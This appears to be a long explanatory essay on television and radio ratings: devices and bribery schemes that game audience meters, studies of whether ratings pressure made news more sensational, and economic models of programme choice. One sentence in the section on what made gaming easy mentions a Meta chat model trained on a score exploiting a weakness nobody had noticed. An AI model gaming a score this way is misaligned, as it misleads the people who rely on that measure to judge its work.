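Radio's portable meter picks up codes that have to be too faint for listeners to notice, so it can miss them in a noisy place. In September 2014, 25-Seven Systems began selling Voltair, a processor that makes the codes easier to detect. It cost $15,000, and by the following summer the company had sold about 650, almost all of them in the United States, according to Radio World. At the list price, stations had spent nearly $10 million on it.

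Nielsen tested Voltair and told its clients that it did not support the device's use. It said Voltair could add audible flaws to the broadcast and give a station credit for "unintelligible listening". With Voltair, the meter picked up more codes in some places where background noise was at least as loud as the programme, but Nielsen could not tell whether anyone there was listening.

The list of stations that had bought a Voltair was not public, and Nielsen said it had no sure way of knowing whether the device had raised anybody's ratings. Radio World reported from an industry conference that Jay Brentlinger, who ran the rival manufacturer Orban, had asked how Nielsen could ensure fair competition without that information. He also wondered whether Orban should start building similar equipment.

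Voltair's maker, Telos Alliance, describes two explanations for the device's effect. It may recover real listeners whom the meters had missed, or it may create "phantom listeners" by making the meters register stations that nobody is following. Telos says dozens of stations switched the device on and off and reported the results, and it cites these trials as proof that Voltair works. But a higher rating with the device on fits both explanations. Testing which is right would require finding out what the people wearing the meters could hear at the moments when Voltair made the difference.

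Some engineers suspected that the original codes were too weak in smooth jazz. If the codes were too weak for that or other kinds of music, Voltair corrected a real error, but only for stations that bought it. If every station had bought one, they would all have paid for the device and most of the competitive advantage would have disappeared.

Canada's ratings agency told stations to turn their Voltairs off while it tested them. Nielsen instead strengthened its codes for everyone. It said it had already been working on this and had sped up because of market conditions. Telos Alliance claimed in *Voltair .... Still Gives You a Ratings Advantage* (2016) that Nielsen had copied some of Voltair's features. Telos then advertised that the device still worked with the new codes. Nielsen still did not support the device but did not stop stations from using it, according to RBR + TVBR.

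### The panel

Someone who knows which homes are in the panel can try to influence them directly. Rex Sparger had investigated the ratings firms for a congressional committee in the early 1960s and studied the weaknesses of Nielsen's meter service. He later obtained the names of 58 Nielsen homes in Ohio and Pennsylvania. Beville says Sparger either followed Nielsen's servicemen on their rounds or stole lists from their unlocked cars.

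Sparger took his plan to Charles Lowe, who was producing a February 1966 CBS special starring his wife, the performer Carol Channing. Lowe apparently agreed to send the 58 homes a questionnaire that they could complete only by watching the whole programme. Each questionnaire came with $3 and the promise of $5 more.

Nielsen's national panel then had about 1,200 homes. If all 58 had watched, and none would have otherwise, the programme's rating would have risen by 4.8 points (58 ÷ 1,200), for $464 in payments. Even if a fifth of the homes would have watched anyway, the gain would have been 3.9 points.

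Nielsen discovered the scheme and left the 58 homes out of that evening's ratings. In March it sued Sparger for $15 million. The next day he told an Oklahoma newspaper that he had rigged the ratings of four network programmes to gather material for a book, which he later said he would call *How to Rig the Ratings for Fun and Profit*. Time reported his boast that he "could make a hit of a show that was a failure."

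In September Sparger signed a court order acknowledging that he had attempted the scheme for money. According to the order, his other attempts had failed because he had the wrong names. Neither account is ideal evidence, because Sparger had a book to promote when he boasted, and the order, which also described Nielsen's security as adequate, contained what Nielsen would have wanted its customers to hear. Nobody has shown that he changed a published rating.

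In one of the smaller attempts Beville mentions, a post office employee in Memphis recognised Arbitron's radio diaries by their envelopes, opened them and sold them to a local disc jockey. Beville considered rigging rare because a schemer needs somebody in broadcasting to pay him, and that person would be risking a career for very little.

In October 2020, police in Mumbai alleged that people had been rigging India's television ratings in this way. The Broadcast Audience Research Council (BARC), owned by broadcasters and advertisers, produces the ratings and had hired Hansa Research to install and manage the meters. The police said some Hansa employees paid homes 200 to 400 rupees a month (roughly $3 to $5) to watch certain channels. The police named several small channels and two prominent news channels, Republic TV and its Hindi-language sister channel, Republic Bharat. NDTV (2020) reported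 that some viewers had testified to being paid to keep Republic on even when they were not watching.

Republic denied the accusation and asked the Supreme Court to hand the case to federal investigators. The court refused to hear the petition and told the channel to go to the high court. Republic was already in conflict with the Mumbai police, who that same month opened an investigation into five of its journalists over a critical report on the city's police chief. In *Mumbai police open investigation into Republic TV journalists* (2020), the Committee to Protect Journalists called on the police to stop trying to intimidate the channel's staff.

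BARC stopped publishing ratings for individual news channels on 15 October 2020 while it reviewed its methods. It kept publishing figures for news as a whole, by state and language. BARC India's *BARC to Pause Audience Estimates (Ratings) of News Channels* (2020) said the review would take about 8 to 12 weeks, but the ratings did not return until March 2022.

The Enforcement Directorate, a federal agency that investigates money laundering, however, reported in September 2022 that it had found no evidence against Republic, according to ThePrint's *No evidence against Republic TV in TRP rigging case*. (TRPs, or television rating points, are India's ratings.) Panel homes denied taking money to watch Republic, and BARC's raw data showed that homes the police had linked to the channel were watching other channels. The agency called the audit the police had relied on "superficial".

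The agency did accuse 16 people, most of them connected with Hansa or with three small entertainment channels, of taking part in a scheme to pay panel homes. It also said that Times Now's ratings needed proper investigation. BARC's head of vigilance had told the agency that the channel approached some homes in 2017, but BARC had not supplied the videos said to show this, which the agency had requested. Times Now denied any involvement. The agency said it had evidence of bribes to watch two other news channels, India Today and News Nation, and was still investigating. Both declined to comment to Sodhi. These allegations come from a charge sheet, which sets out what investigators believe and is not a court's finding.

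In March 2024 a Mumbai court allowed the police to withdraw their case against Republic's editor-in-chief, Arnab Goswami, and 21 others. ThePrint's *Court allows Mumbai police to withdraw `fake TRP' case* reports that the prosecutor said witnesses had contradicted one another, nobody who felt cheated had come forward, and a conviction was unlikely. According to Scroll.in, he also said that neither BARC nor the advertisers had claimed that an offence took place. That is odd, because the case began with a complaint that BARC had lodged through Hansa. The withdrawal left open whether anybody had paid panel homes, and for which channels.

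If the payments did happen, they raised ratings without any change to the programmes. Advertisers could not tell that the extra viewers did not exist, so money would have moved from honest channels to dishonest ones.

### What made gaming easy

BARC's panel had 45,000 homes to represent India's 197 million television households, and only 1,800 of the panel homes were in Mumbai. If nine of those 1,800 are watching a news channel, its rating there is 0.5. If somebody pays five more to watch, the rating rises to 0.78, an increase of more than half. The same bribe would raise the rating of a channel with 180 homes by less than 3 percent, so small channels have the most to gain.

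Ratings firms protect their panels by keeping the homes secret, but the people who install and repair the meters have to know the addresses. Sparger got his names through Nielsen's servicemen, and the Indian allegations centred on Hansa's field staff, whom the charge sheet described as poorly paid. A larger panel would make bribery more expensive, but it wouldn't prevent hyping or misspelling newscast titles, which work equally well whatever the panel's size.

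Everybody knew the survey dates and the counting rules. Advertisers needed to know how a firm produced a rating to judge what it was worth, and in 1962 the FTC ordered the three main ratings firms to stop overstating their accuracy. Its chairman said the orders were meant to make the firms publish their methods in enough detail for buyers to assess them. Stations could read the same explanations and plan around them. People had to work out these tactics, whereas training a model on a score can exploit a weakness that nobody has noticed, as happened with Meta's chat model.

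Broadcasters had large financial incentives to raise their ratings, which helped to set advertising prices, the sale price of a station and its managers' bonuses. Producers sometimes cheated by manipulating the programme itself, as when the makers of some American quiz shows fixed the results in the 1950s. When Congress investigated, every producer who testified said they had to do it to win a large audience and a high rating, according to the investigation's chief counsel.

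A rating can be too useful to give up even when people distrust it. Business Standard's *Broadcasters want Barc ratings back* (2026) reports that BARC's ratings were suspended again in 2026 and that Indian broadcasters were asking for them back by September.

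## Did the pursuit of ratings make programmes more sensational?

Since at least the 1950s, critics have accused broadcasters of chasing ratings with violence, scandal and trickery. The accusation makes two claims. The first is that the need for ratings led broadcasters to make programmes more sensational, and the second is that sensational programmes drew larger audiences. The first could be true without the second if, for example, a station filled its news with crime because its managers wrongly believed viewers wanted it.

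### Quiz shows and the "vast wasteland"

In June 1955 CBS launched *The $64,000 Question*, a quiz in which contestants could keep doubling their winnings by answering harder questions. It became the most popular programme on American television, and other producers quickly copied it. NBC's *Twenty-One* began honestly in 1956, but contestants on the first show got so many answers wrong that it was painful to watch. The sponsor, which made the tonic Geritol, was furious, and the producers then started rehearsing contestants and giving them the answers. They told Herbert Stempel, a champion they thought viewers had tired of, to lose to Charles Van Doren, a charming university teacher. Van Doren won $129,000, and in November 1959 he admitted the fraud to a congressional committee. Congress made rigging a quiz show a federal crime the next year.

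The producers who later blamed the need for high ratings had an obvious motive to do so, but the order of events supports them. The cheating on *Twenty-One* began after an honest show had displeased the sponsor. Sponsors also had more direct power than they do now. Executives of Revlon, the cosmetics company that paid for *The $64,000 Question*, met its producers every week and told them which contestants they wanted to keep. The scandal is evidence about sponsors' control of programmes as well as about ratings.

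Soon afterwards, the new chairman of the Federal Communications Commission (FCC) made the best-known attack on American television. Minow (1961), in *Television and the Public Interest*, told broadcasters that if they watched their own stations for a whole day they would see a "vast wasteland". He complained about violence, but also about game shows, formula comedies and too many commercials. He noted that the networks planned to fill 59 of the next season's 73½ prime evening hours with action-adventure, situation comedy, variety, quizzes and films. He also rejected the defence that ratings proved the public was getting what it wanted. He argued that a rating counts the people who watched what was on and cannot show what they would have watched if broadcasters had offered something better.

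Minow was arguing for reform and did not try to separate the effect of ratings from that of other changes in television. WNYC Studios' *50th anniversary of wasteland speech* reports that television had spread from about one in ten American families in the late 1940s to about nine in ten by the time he spoke. Over the same years, the networks replaced much of their live drama from New York with filmed series from Hollywood, including many westerns and detective shows. That change alone would probably have led to more gunfights on television.

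### Violence and the price of young viewers

In *Channeling Violence*, Hamilton (1998) treats television violence as economists treat pollution. A factory that pollutes a river doesn't pay for the damage downstream, and a broadcaster that shows a violent film doesn't pay for the harm if the film makes some viewers more aggressive. Both will therefore do more harm than they would if they had to pay for all of it.

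Hamilton argues that violent programmes are profitable because of who watches them. Their heaviest viewers are men aged 18 to 34, followed by women of the same age, and advertisers pay extra to reach young adults. Suppose advertisers pay $20 for every thousand viewers under 35 and $5 for every thousand older ones. A violent film with 3 million younger viewers and 2 million older ones would earn $70,000 per advertisement. A family drama with 1 million younger viewers and 5 million older ones would earn $45,000. A network would choose the violent film even though the drama had the higher rating.

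If Hamilton is right, part of what critics blame on ratings comes from advertisers paying more for some viewers than for others. The effects of ratings and of these prices are hard to separate, because advertisers could not pay more for young viewers until ratings firms reported viewers' ages. But cinemas, which rely on ticket sales, also show a lot of violent films, so some of the violence on television would surely have been there under any system that charged for entertainment.

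Campaigners' counts of violent scenes are much weaker evidence. The Parents Television Council, an American pressure group, compared the first two weeks of the November sweeps in 1998, 2000 and 2002 on six networks. Next TV's *PTC Decries 'Bloodbath TV'* reports that violence per hour rose by 134 percent in the 9 to 10 pm slot and by 41 percent in the early evening "family hour". The networks depended on ratings in all three years, so something else must explain the rise. Because every count came from a sweeps period, the figures can't show whether sweeps were more violent than other weeks.

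### Sweeps against ordinary weeks

Comparing sweeps with ordinary weeks is, in principle, a good way to isolate the effect of ratings. A station has the same owner, cameras and rivals in November, a sweeps month, as in October, but far more money depends on its November audience. If its news becomes more lurid in November and less so in December, the pursuit of ratings is a likely cause.

Surprisingly few researchers have compared the news in sweeps weeks with the news in ordinary weeks. Abdul (1989), in *The effects of sweeps*, recorded the late news on five Chicago stations from Monday to Friday in one sweeps week and one ordinary week, both chosen at random. Coders timed each item in seconds and classified it as hard or soft news. The amounts of both kinds changed significantly between the two weeks. But Abdul set out to test whether the amounts would change, not whether soft news would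 grow at the expense of hard news, so this result does not establish that sweeps made the news more sensational.

Two weeks are also too few. If a big trial or a snowstorm fell in one of them, all five stations would have covered it, and the difference between the weeks would look like an effect of sweeps. Recording more stations in the same city would not help. A convincing study would need many sweeps periods and many ordinary weeks, preferably in several cities. As late as 2005, Sinner's *Sensationalism in local Tv news* still described whether sensationalism increases during ratings periods as a gap in the research.

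People in the business had fewer doubts. In *From Silly to Shameless* (2001), Potter, a former network correspondent, described sweeps as a month of "music and melodrama, titillation and tie-ins". She added that the stunts had stopped working, since stations from Salt Lake City to Washington were losing viewers anyway. TVNewsCheck's *Stations No Longer Saving Best For Sweeps* later quoted Jerry Gumbert, who ran a consultancy for stations, as saying that sweeps stories had become far less gimmicky, though critics accused one Philadelphia station of going back to the old ways. Both accounts assume that stations had behaved differently when the diaries went out. That agrees with what Beville conceded about local news and is probably right, but nobody has measured the size of the difference well.

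Even a good measurement would miss part of the effect, because a station that was sensational all year to build an audience for the next survey would show no change in November.

### More channels, more crime?

Other researchers have asked whether news becomes more sensational as competition for viewers increases. *Sensationalism versus public affairs content of local TV news: Pennsylvania revisited* (1994) repeated an earlier study of ten Pennsylvania stations. In 1976, contrary to what critics said, the stations had given most of their news time to local public affairs. By 1992 they were giving significantly more time to sensational and human-interest stories and less to local government, politics and education.

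The earlier study defined this group broadly. *Presentation and impact of market-driven journalism on sensationalism in global TV news* (Wang, 2012) quotes its list, which included crime, disasters, fires and "amusing, heartwarming, shocking, or curious vignettes" about local people, so a report about a rescued dog would have counted as well as one about a murder.

The Pennsylvania stations depended on ratings in both years, including 1976, when public affairs filled most of their news. Ratings alone therefore can't explain the change. By 1992 cable had given viewers many more channels, portable cameras and live trucks had made fires and crime scenes easier to cover, and the FCC had dropped its guidelines on how much news and public affairs a station should carry. More competition may well have made stations try harder to raise their ratings, but a comparison of two years can't separate that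 effect from those of the other changes.

The Netherlands went through a similar shift after commercial television arrived in 1989. *Arousing news characteristics in Dutch television news 1990-2004* (Hendriks Vettehen, Beentjes and colleagues, 2011) examined 3,024 stories from six news programmes and found that all six of the emotionally arousing features the study measured became more common. This comparison has the same weakness, because Dutch newsrooms also got new equipment and new ideas about journalism in those years.

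Comparing countries in a single year avoids the problem of changing technology. Hendriks Vettehen, Zhou and colleagues (2012), in *Competitive pressure and arousing television news*, coded 3,028 stories from 12 news programmes in seven markets in the autumn of 2007. They looked for dramatic subjects such as crime and disasters, dramatic pictures, fast cutting, decorative transitions between shots, anonymous members of the public giving their views, and named individuals used to personalise the story. Stories in the more competitive markets averaged 1.44 dramatic shots a minute, against 1.01 in the less competitive ones, and had more than twice as many of these named individuals.

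The effects were small. Competition accounted for 1 to 4 percent of the variation in each feature among stories. The paper treats all six features as support for its hypothesis, but its averages show fewer decorative transitions in the competitive markets (0.70 a minute against 1.16).

The choice of markets matters too. Only 3 percent of stories in mainland China had a dramatic subject, compared with 28 percent in Taiwan and Hong Kong. The mainland stories all came from the state broadcaster, so political control could easily explain the gap. In Western Europe, the "high competition" markets were France and the Netherlands, and the "low competition" ones were the two language communities of Belgium. All four had two main evening newscasts, so the contrast rested on the size of the country and the presence of a cable news channel. Competition made no significant difference to the choice of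 subjects in these markets.

*Sensationalism in news coverage* (2020) does more to separate the effects of competition from those of dependence on advertising. It uses 13,444 news items from 29 stations in 14 television systems, almost all of them European. For each system, it measures how much of television's income was commercial and how widely the audience was spread among channels. The two measures were only weakly correlated (0.36), so the study could estimate their effects separately.

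This study counted a story's topic as sensational if it involved crime, corruption, violence, disasters, terrorism, sex, drugs or celebrities. By that definition, even a careful investigation of a corrupt minister has a sensational topic. The study also recorded whether an ordinary citizen appeared in the story and whether it used music, graphics or visual effects. A story that was sensational on one of these measures was only slightly more likely to be sensational on another.

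The odds that a story had a sensational topic were 23 percent higher on commercial channels than on public ones. If 40 percent of a public channel's stories had such topics, the figure for a commercial channel would be about 45 percent. The gap was wider in systems where more channels competed for the audience. Dependence on advertising did not predict the choice of topics, but it predicted more appearances by ordinary people. Competition predicted more music and effects on both public and commercial channels.

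This is some of the best evidence that competition matters, and it suggests a modest effect. But it compares only 14 systems at about the same time, so national habits of journalism could explain part of the pattern. Wang's own comparison of 14 countries also linked competition with sensational news. However, she found more sensational news in countries that mix public and commercial broadcasting than in purely commercial systems, which counts against the view that advertising is the main cause.

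### Did better journalism lose viewers?

If sensational news attracts higher ratings, stations that refuse to make it should lose viewers. From 1998 to 2002 the Project for Excellence in Journalism, a think tank affiliated with Columbia University, tested this by grading American local newscasts and comparing the grades with their ratings. According to Pew Research Center's *Local TV News Project 2000* (2000), a team of local television journalists defined a good newscast as one that covered the whole community and a broad range of topics, was locally relevant, gave several points of view and used authoritative sources. Coders awarded points for these qualities, and the totals became grades from A to F.

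A low grade is only a rough sign of sensationalism, because presentation counted for very little in the grading. A dull newscast with few sources could score as badly as a lurid one, and a well-sourced murder report could score well.

The first round covered 61 stations in 20 cities and found that the best stations were more likely to succeed than fail, but that the lowest-scoring ones were just as likely to succeed as the best (Pew Research Center's *Local TV News Project 1998* (1999)). Both groups were very small. Ratings were rising at five of the eight best stations and four of the seven worst, according to The Wilson Quarterly's *Four-Star TV News*. In 1999 the Project for Excellence in Journalism reported rising ratings at 44 percent of stations graded A or B, 43 percent of those graded C and 38 percent of those graded D or F.

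The project's case looked strongest in 2000. Across 146 stations over three years, 64 percent of "A" stations had rising ratings, nearly double the figure for most other grades. But only about a tenth of stations, or roughly 15, earned an A, so the margin of error around 64 percent is about 24 points either way. Among that year's ten best and ten worst stations, six of each had rising ratings.

The advantage then shrank. Pew Research Center's *Local TV News Project 2001* (2001) put the success rate of "A" stations over four years at 55 percent, and in that year's sample "B" stations did better. Pertilla and Belt's *How Strong is the Case for Quality?* acknowledges that by 2002 the figure was 47 percent and that "D" stations did best in the latest sample. These percentages are not strictly comparable. By 2001 more than three-quarters of stations were losing viewers, so the project had begun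 to count a station as successful if its ratings trend was better than average. TV Technology's *News You Can Lose* noted that 11 of the 12 "A" stations in 2002 had flat or falling ratings.

Pertilla and Belt responded by combining ratings with two other measures, the audience aged 18 to 54 and how well a newscast kept the viewers of the programme before it. Quality had a statistically significant relationship with this combined index. Broadcasters cared about both added measures, so there was good reason to include them. But researchers who change their measure after the original result weakens are more likely to find a favourable result by chance.

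The clearest results concerned how well newscasts kept the audience of the programme before them, which the trade calls the lead-in. In the 2001 sample, 63 percent of "A" and "B" stations kept or increased their lead-in audience, compared with 27 percent of "C" stations and 20 percent of "D" stations. Both "F" stations also increased theirs. This measure has its own bias, because a newscast can easily gain viewers after an unpopular programme but will almost certainly lose some after a hit.

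A few of the project's findings directly concern sensational content. Over three years, good stations with rising ratings aired fewer crime stories than good stations with falling ratings. In 2001, the stations doing well in the ratings were the least likely to show interviews with crime victims or their relatives. Late newscasts in New York more than doubled their coverage of celebrities between 1998 and 2001 while losing viewers faster than 78 percent of late newscasts in other large markets. But the Chicago station WBBM tried a deliberately serious newscast and failed to win an audience. The project attributed this to the newscast's mix of very long and very short stories, but it reached that explanation only after the fact.

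Two of the project's researchers, Todd Belt and Marion Just, later re-examined the full data, nearly 34,000 stories from 154 stations in 50 markets, and concluded that solid reporting drew better ratings than tabloid news. In Pacific Standard's *Local News*, Just said that stations had no reason to expect good journalism to drive viewers away.

In CJR's *Too Good to Be True?*, Michael Schudson and Danielle Haas raise three objections. Good journalism costs more, and the study did not examine whether the extra viewers brought in enough revenue to cover it. Stations may promote their rare investigations heavily, so the advertising may draw the viewers rather than the reporting. And high ratings may come before good reporting, because they give a station more money to spend on it. Belt and Just replied that resources and ratings were uncorrelated in their data, but they also wrote that budgets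 shrink when ratings fall. In the project's own 2001 survey, 54 percent of stations that had added staff had average or better ratings trends, compared with a third of those that had not. This fits both the view that higher ratings pay for more staff and the view that reporters attract viewers.

The five years of data are evidence against the belief that a station has to be sensational to survive, though they do not establish that quality raises ratings. Over the whole period, "A" stations did at least as well in the ratings as stations with low grades and were more likely than stations with any other grade to gain market share. Good stations were also generally better at keeping their lead-in audience.

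### How producers could misread their audience

Many news directors found this hard to believe. One critic told TV Technology that *America's Funniest Home Videos* got twice the rating of a Senate debate, and that stations had a reason for showing "mother-daughter breast implants during sweeps". But there are several ways in which ratings can mislead even people who study them every day.

Stations that got ratings only during the sweeps, when they and their rivals were all running heavily advertised stunts, could not tell how many viewers they would have had without the stunts. If ratings rose, stations credited the stunt, even when viewers had come for a network miniseries that ended just before the news. Bob Jordan of the Florida station WFTV told Adweek that most sweeps stories do not raise ratings, and that a strong lead-in helps more than a stunt. The quality project had a related problem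 because, according to the Pew Research Center, it also took its ratings from sweeps periods.

Stations in cities with meters had the opposite problem, because they got so much detail about each night's audience. Karen Foss, a long-serving anchor in St. Louis, said in WNYC Studios' *local news local democracy* that consultants went through the ratings minute by minute. Her station often got "the call" the day after it ran a detailed political story.

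Suppose a newscast has 100,000 viewers, and 3,000 of them switch off during a report on the city budget but only 1,000 during a report on a robbery. The robbery report gets the better minute-by-minute ratings. Now suppose that regular robbery reports cause 1 percent of the audience to give up on the newscast every month. After a year it will have lost 11 percent of its viewers, far more than switched off during the budget report. The station's managers will see the ratings fall, but they won't be able to tell from any night's figures that the robbery reports are the cause, and they may well respond by running more of them.

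People may also be drawn to news they don't respect. Hendriks Vettehen and Zhou's paper reviews earlier experiments, which found that arousing subjects or flashy production could get viewers' attention but also led them to rate stories as less sound journalism. Still, according to the European Journalism Observatory's *When a dog bites a man, that is not news*, researchers have linked commercial pressure to sensational news more often than they have shown that such news attracts viewers or keeps them watching.

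A belief like this can spread through the industry in at least two ways. Belt and Just observe that television journalists change jobs so often that newsrooms across the country come to share the same ideas. Consultants can also spread ideas, because they work for many stations at once. In the project's 2001 survey of 118 news directors, more than half said they got mostly or entirely general advice, and 52 percent said their consultants pushed certain kinds of story, usually health and consumer news. *We Interrupt This Newscast*, the 2007 book based on the project, devotes a chapter to what it calls the fallacy of "hook and hold", the idea that a newscast should open with alarming pictures and then keep people watching by promising something lighter at the end. If nearly every station follows the same advice, nobody can see how well a different approach would do.

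The low cost of crime stories can help sustain a mistaken belief that audiences prefer them. A crew can film police tape and be back within the hour, while an investigation may take weeks and produce nothing. Half of the stations in the 2001 survey had suffered budget cuts or layoffs in the past year, yet two-thirds had added hours of news. By 2000, 53 percent of stories in the most popular news slots came from outside feeds or had pictures but no reporter, double the proportion two years earlier. A manager under this pressure would choose the crime story even if it drew no more viewers than the investigation, and would find it more comfortable to say that the audience wants crime stories than to admit that the station can't afford anything else.

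Owners also affect what stations cover. When the broadcasting group Sinclair bought local stations, the stations cut their coverage of local crime, although they still depended on ratings. Advertisers sometimes interfered directly too. In the 2001 survey, 53 percent of news directors said advertisers had pressed them to run favourable stories or drop unfavourable ones, and car dealers were a frequent example.

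### How strong is the case for each kind of programme?

The evidence that ratings made programmes more sensational is strongest for the quiz shows of the 1950s. The producers explained how and why they had rigged the shows, and the rigged version of a programme can be compared with an honest version of the same one. They almost certainly rigged the shows because they needed a large audience to please sponsors. Viewers liked the rigged shows as long as they thought the contests were real.

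Competition for ratings probably contributed to the growth of crime and human-interest stories in American local news after the 1970s. How much is unknown, because cheaper cameras, looser regulation and tighter budgets also encouraged these stories. Stations probably made their news more lurid during the sweeps, but the studies are too small to show by how much. The evidence that this won them viewers over the long run is weak.

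National news in Europe allows better comparisons, which show smaller effects. Commercial channels choose sensational topics somewhat more often than public ones, especially where many channels compete. Public channels also need viewers, if only to justify their funding, so this gap may understate how much the pursuit of an audience makes all channels more sensational.

Violent drama is the least certain case. Hamilton explains convincingly why a network would show more of it than its total audience would justify, but the explanation depends on advertisers paying more for young adults. A network that sold all viewers at the same price would still have wanted high ratings, and might have shown less violence to get them.

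## Would a perfectly accurate count have rewarded good programmes?

If a ratings service recorded exactly what every person in the country watched, with no refusals, forgotten programmes or bribed homes, broadcasters would no longer drop a programme because the ratings firm had missed part of its audience. But they would still know only which programme each person had on, not how much anyone valued it, what people would rather have watched, or whether they were glad afterwards to have watched it.

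Paul Klein, who had run audience measurement at NBC, thought these gaps mattered more than errors in the count. He argued in a TV Guide article that the trouble with ratings was irrelevance, not inaccuracy, according to the reading notes *Klein (1971) Why you watch What you watch* (2015). He complained, for example, that household ratings ignore how many people in a home are watching, which firms could fix by counting people. Other faults would remain even with a perfect count, and economists have studied some of them since the 1950s.

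### Why rivals show the same thing

In 1952 the economist Peter Steiner asked what competing stations would broadcast if each wanted only the largest possible audience. *Program Competition, Diversity, and Multichannel Bundling in the New Video Industry*, by Wildman and Owen, reviews his model and its successors. Suppose three rival channels compete for 10,000 people who are free at eight in the evening. Of these, 7,000 will watch only comedy, 2,000 only drama and 1,000 only documentaries.

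If all three channels show comedy, each gets a third of 7,000, or about 2,333 viewers. A channel that switched to drama would get the whole drama audience, but that is only 2,000 people. So all three stay with comedy, and 3,000 people find nothing they want to watch. If one company owned all three channels, a second comedy would only take viewers from its first, so the company would show one programme of each type and reach all 10,000 people.

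A more accurate count doesn't help the people who want drama, and it could even hurt them. If a faulty panel had put the drama audience at 2,400, a fifth too high, one channel would have switched to drama and 2,000 more people would have had something to watch.

More channels help, but slowly. A fourth channel would show drama, since a fourth comedy would get only 1,750 viewers. The fifth, sixth and seventh would all go back to comedy. An eighth channel could get 1,000 viewers with documentaries, but it would do just as well with another comedy. All this assumes that 1,000 viewers are enough to pay for a programme. If a programme needs 1,500, the market stops at four comedies and one drama, however many channels are technically possible, and the single owner would not make documentaries either. (A chat assistant can write a different answer for each user, so it has less need to choose between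 audiences.)

Steiner concluded that a monopoly might serve viewers better than competition. His conclusion depends on the assumption that people switch off when their favourite type of programme is not on. Beebe challenged this assumption with counterexamples in *Institutional Structure and Program Choices in Television Markets* (1977). Suppose everyone would rather watch a game show than nothing, although it is nobody's first choice. The single owner can then put the game show on one channel, reach all 10,000 people and save the cost of the comedy, the drama and the documentary.

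Three rivals would serve these viewers better. Two would show comedy, with 3,500 viewers each, and the third would show the game show to the 3,000 people who wanted drama or documentaries. Then 7,000 people would get their first choice, whereas nobody does under the single owner. *A Theory of Broadcast Media Concentration and Commercial Advertising* (Cunningham and Alexander, 2002) reports Beebe's conclusion that the best form of ownership depends on what viewers like and how many channels there are.

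Steiner also assumed that adverts drive nobody away. Anderson and Coate (1999), in *Market Provision of Broadcasting*, object that the older models fix both the number of adverts and the price per viewer, although these determine what a programme earns. If viewers dislike adverts, the amount of advertising works like a price. When two channels show equally good comedies, viewers would switch to the one with fewer adverts. The channels might then keep cutting adverts until neither earned much, so they have a reason to show different programmes instead.

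This weakens Steiner's result less where the law keeps advertising below the level channels would choose, as it did in the European Union when Anderson and Gabszewicz (2005) made this point in *The media and advertising*. Channels that are all at the legal limit have less reason to worry that a rival will undercut them.

American television became more varied as channels multiplied. Noam, in *Public-Interest Programming by American Commercial Television*, reports that the average cable system could carry 14 channels in 1976 and 53 in 1996. The three big networks had aimed at the middle of public taste. Cable added round-the-clock news and nature documentaries, but also more explicit and violent films. Noam's model predicts that the first channel will aim where most viewers are, and that later ones will spread out to programmes of both higher and lower cultural value. He adds that the most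 demanding programmes may still attract too few people to cover their costs.

More variety can also mean lower quality. *Is Having More Channels Really Better?* models channels that choose both the type of programme and how good to make it, and finds that quality may fall when there are more competitors. One likely reason is that a channel with a smaller share of the audience earns less from each improvement.

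### How much viewers care

A viewer who is half asleep adds as much to even a perfect count as one who has waited all week for the programme. *Television Programming, Monopolistic Competition, and Welfare* (Spence and Owen, 1977) examines how this affects the choice of programmes. If 100 people value a quiz at $1 each and 60 people value a play at $5 each, the play is worth $300 to its viewers and the quiz is worth $100, but the quiz has the higher rating. A channel that earns the same from every viewer will show the quiz.

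Wildman and Owen describe the general result that competing channels funded by advertising show fewer programmes with small audiences, fewer expensive ones and fewer that some people value very highly than would benefit viewers most.

If viewers paid directly, the play could charge $5 and take $300, while the quiz could take only $100. But the play's takings match its full value only because everyone in its audience values it equally. An opera that 10 people value at $20 each and another 50 value at $3 each is worth $350 in all. At a price of $20 it takes $200, and at $3 it takes $180. If it costs $250 to make, nobody will make it, although it is worth $100 more than it costs.

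If the opera costs only $150, a company will make it, charge $20 and shut out the 50 people who would have paid $3. Letting them watch would have cost nothing, because one person watching doesn't stop anyone else from watching. Anderson and Coate likewise find that letting channels charge for programmes can lower the total benefit to society.

Prices also reflect what people can afford. Somebody who would pay $20 for the opera may be richer, but no fonder of opera, than somebody who would pay $3. Noam accepts that pay television serves unusual tastes better but creates inequalities.

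It can even harm people who never wanted the new programme. Wildman and Owen explain that if enough viewers leave a free programme for a paid one, the free programme loses income and may get worse or disappear. Their example is major boxing matches, which had moved to pay television although advertising-funded channels would almost certainly have carried them.

Payment by viewers still removes much of the bias against small, enthusiastic audiences. A cable channel earns money from subscribers' fees as well as advertising, and Ji, Lin and Waterman (2013) explain that, in theory, either source of income can grow when a channel stops trying to please everybody. Behrens (1996) reported in *We have here the lions nipping at PBS's heels* that, by the end of 1996, more cable networks were trying to attract the small audiences that public broadcasting had been set up to serve.

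### The least objectionable programme

Steiner assumed that viewers know what they want and switch off if it isn't on. Klein thought that real viewers instead decided to watch television first, then went through the channels until they found something that didn't annoy them enough to make them move on. He called this the theory of the "least objectionable program".

His main evidence was that the number of homes using television hardly depended on what the networks showed. Napoli's later review of ratings studies supports this. It found that the total number of people watching at a given hour is stable and depends mostly on who is free, though how they divide among programmes is much harder to predict.

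If Klein was right, a network gains more by avoiding offence than by giving anyone great pleasure. In a simple example, 100 people will watch television at nine o'clock whatever is on, and they can choose between two channels. One shows an unusual drama that 30 of them love and 70 can't stand. The other shows a comedy that everyone finds tolerable, and gets the other 70. If the first channel replaces its drama with a similar comedy, its audience rises from 30 to 50.

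Total viewing is still 100, so the ratings show no loss, although 30 people have lost a programme they loved and nobody has gained one. In Steiner's model the neglected viewers switch off, so a broadcaster could notice their absence, whereas Klein's viewers keep watching and are counted as satisfied. This gives some support to Minow's complaint that ratings could not show what viewers were missing.

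However, stable viewing does not prove that people dislike what they watch. Restaurants fill up every lunchtime because people are hungry, but most diners may still enjoy the food. The theory also fits an era of three networks better than one of fifty channels, when viewers who dislike one programme have many more to try. Klein expected someone to find a way to deliver more satisfying programmes, and he later helped develop pay-per-view channels.

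### Choosing and approving

People may also choose a programme freely, enjoy it and later regret staying up to watch it. Television offers immediate pleasure with almost no immediate sacrifice, so people with imperfect self-control may watch more than they think is good for them. The economists Bruno Frey, Christine Benesch and Alois Stutzer tested this idea with European survey data in 2007. Heavy viewers reported lower satisfaction with their lives, especially if their time was valuable and they gave up more by watching.

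The theory predicts that pattern, but unhappiness or loneliness may also lead people to watch more television. The study also compared amounts of viewing, not kinds of programme, so it cannot show that people were more likely to regret programmes with high ratings than programmes with low ones.

Jon Kleinberg, Sendhil Mullainathan and Manish Raghavan later modelled this conflict mathematically for online platforms. In their model, users' impulses can conflict with their considered wishes. The company sincerely wants to make its users happy, but it can observe only what they do.

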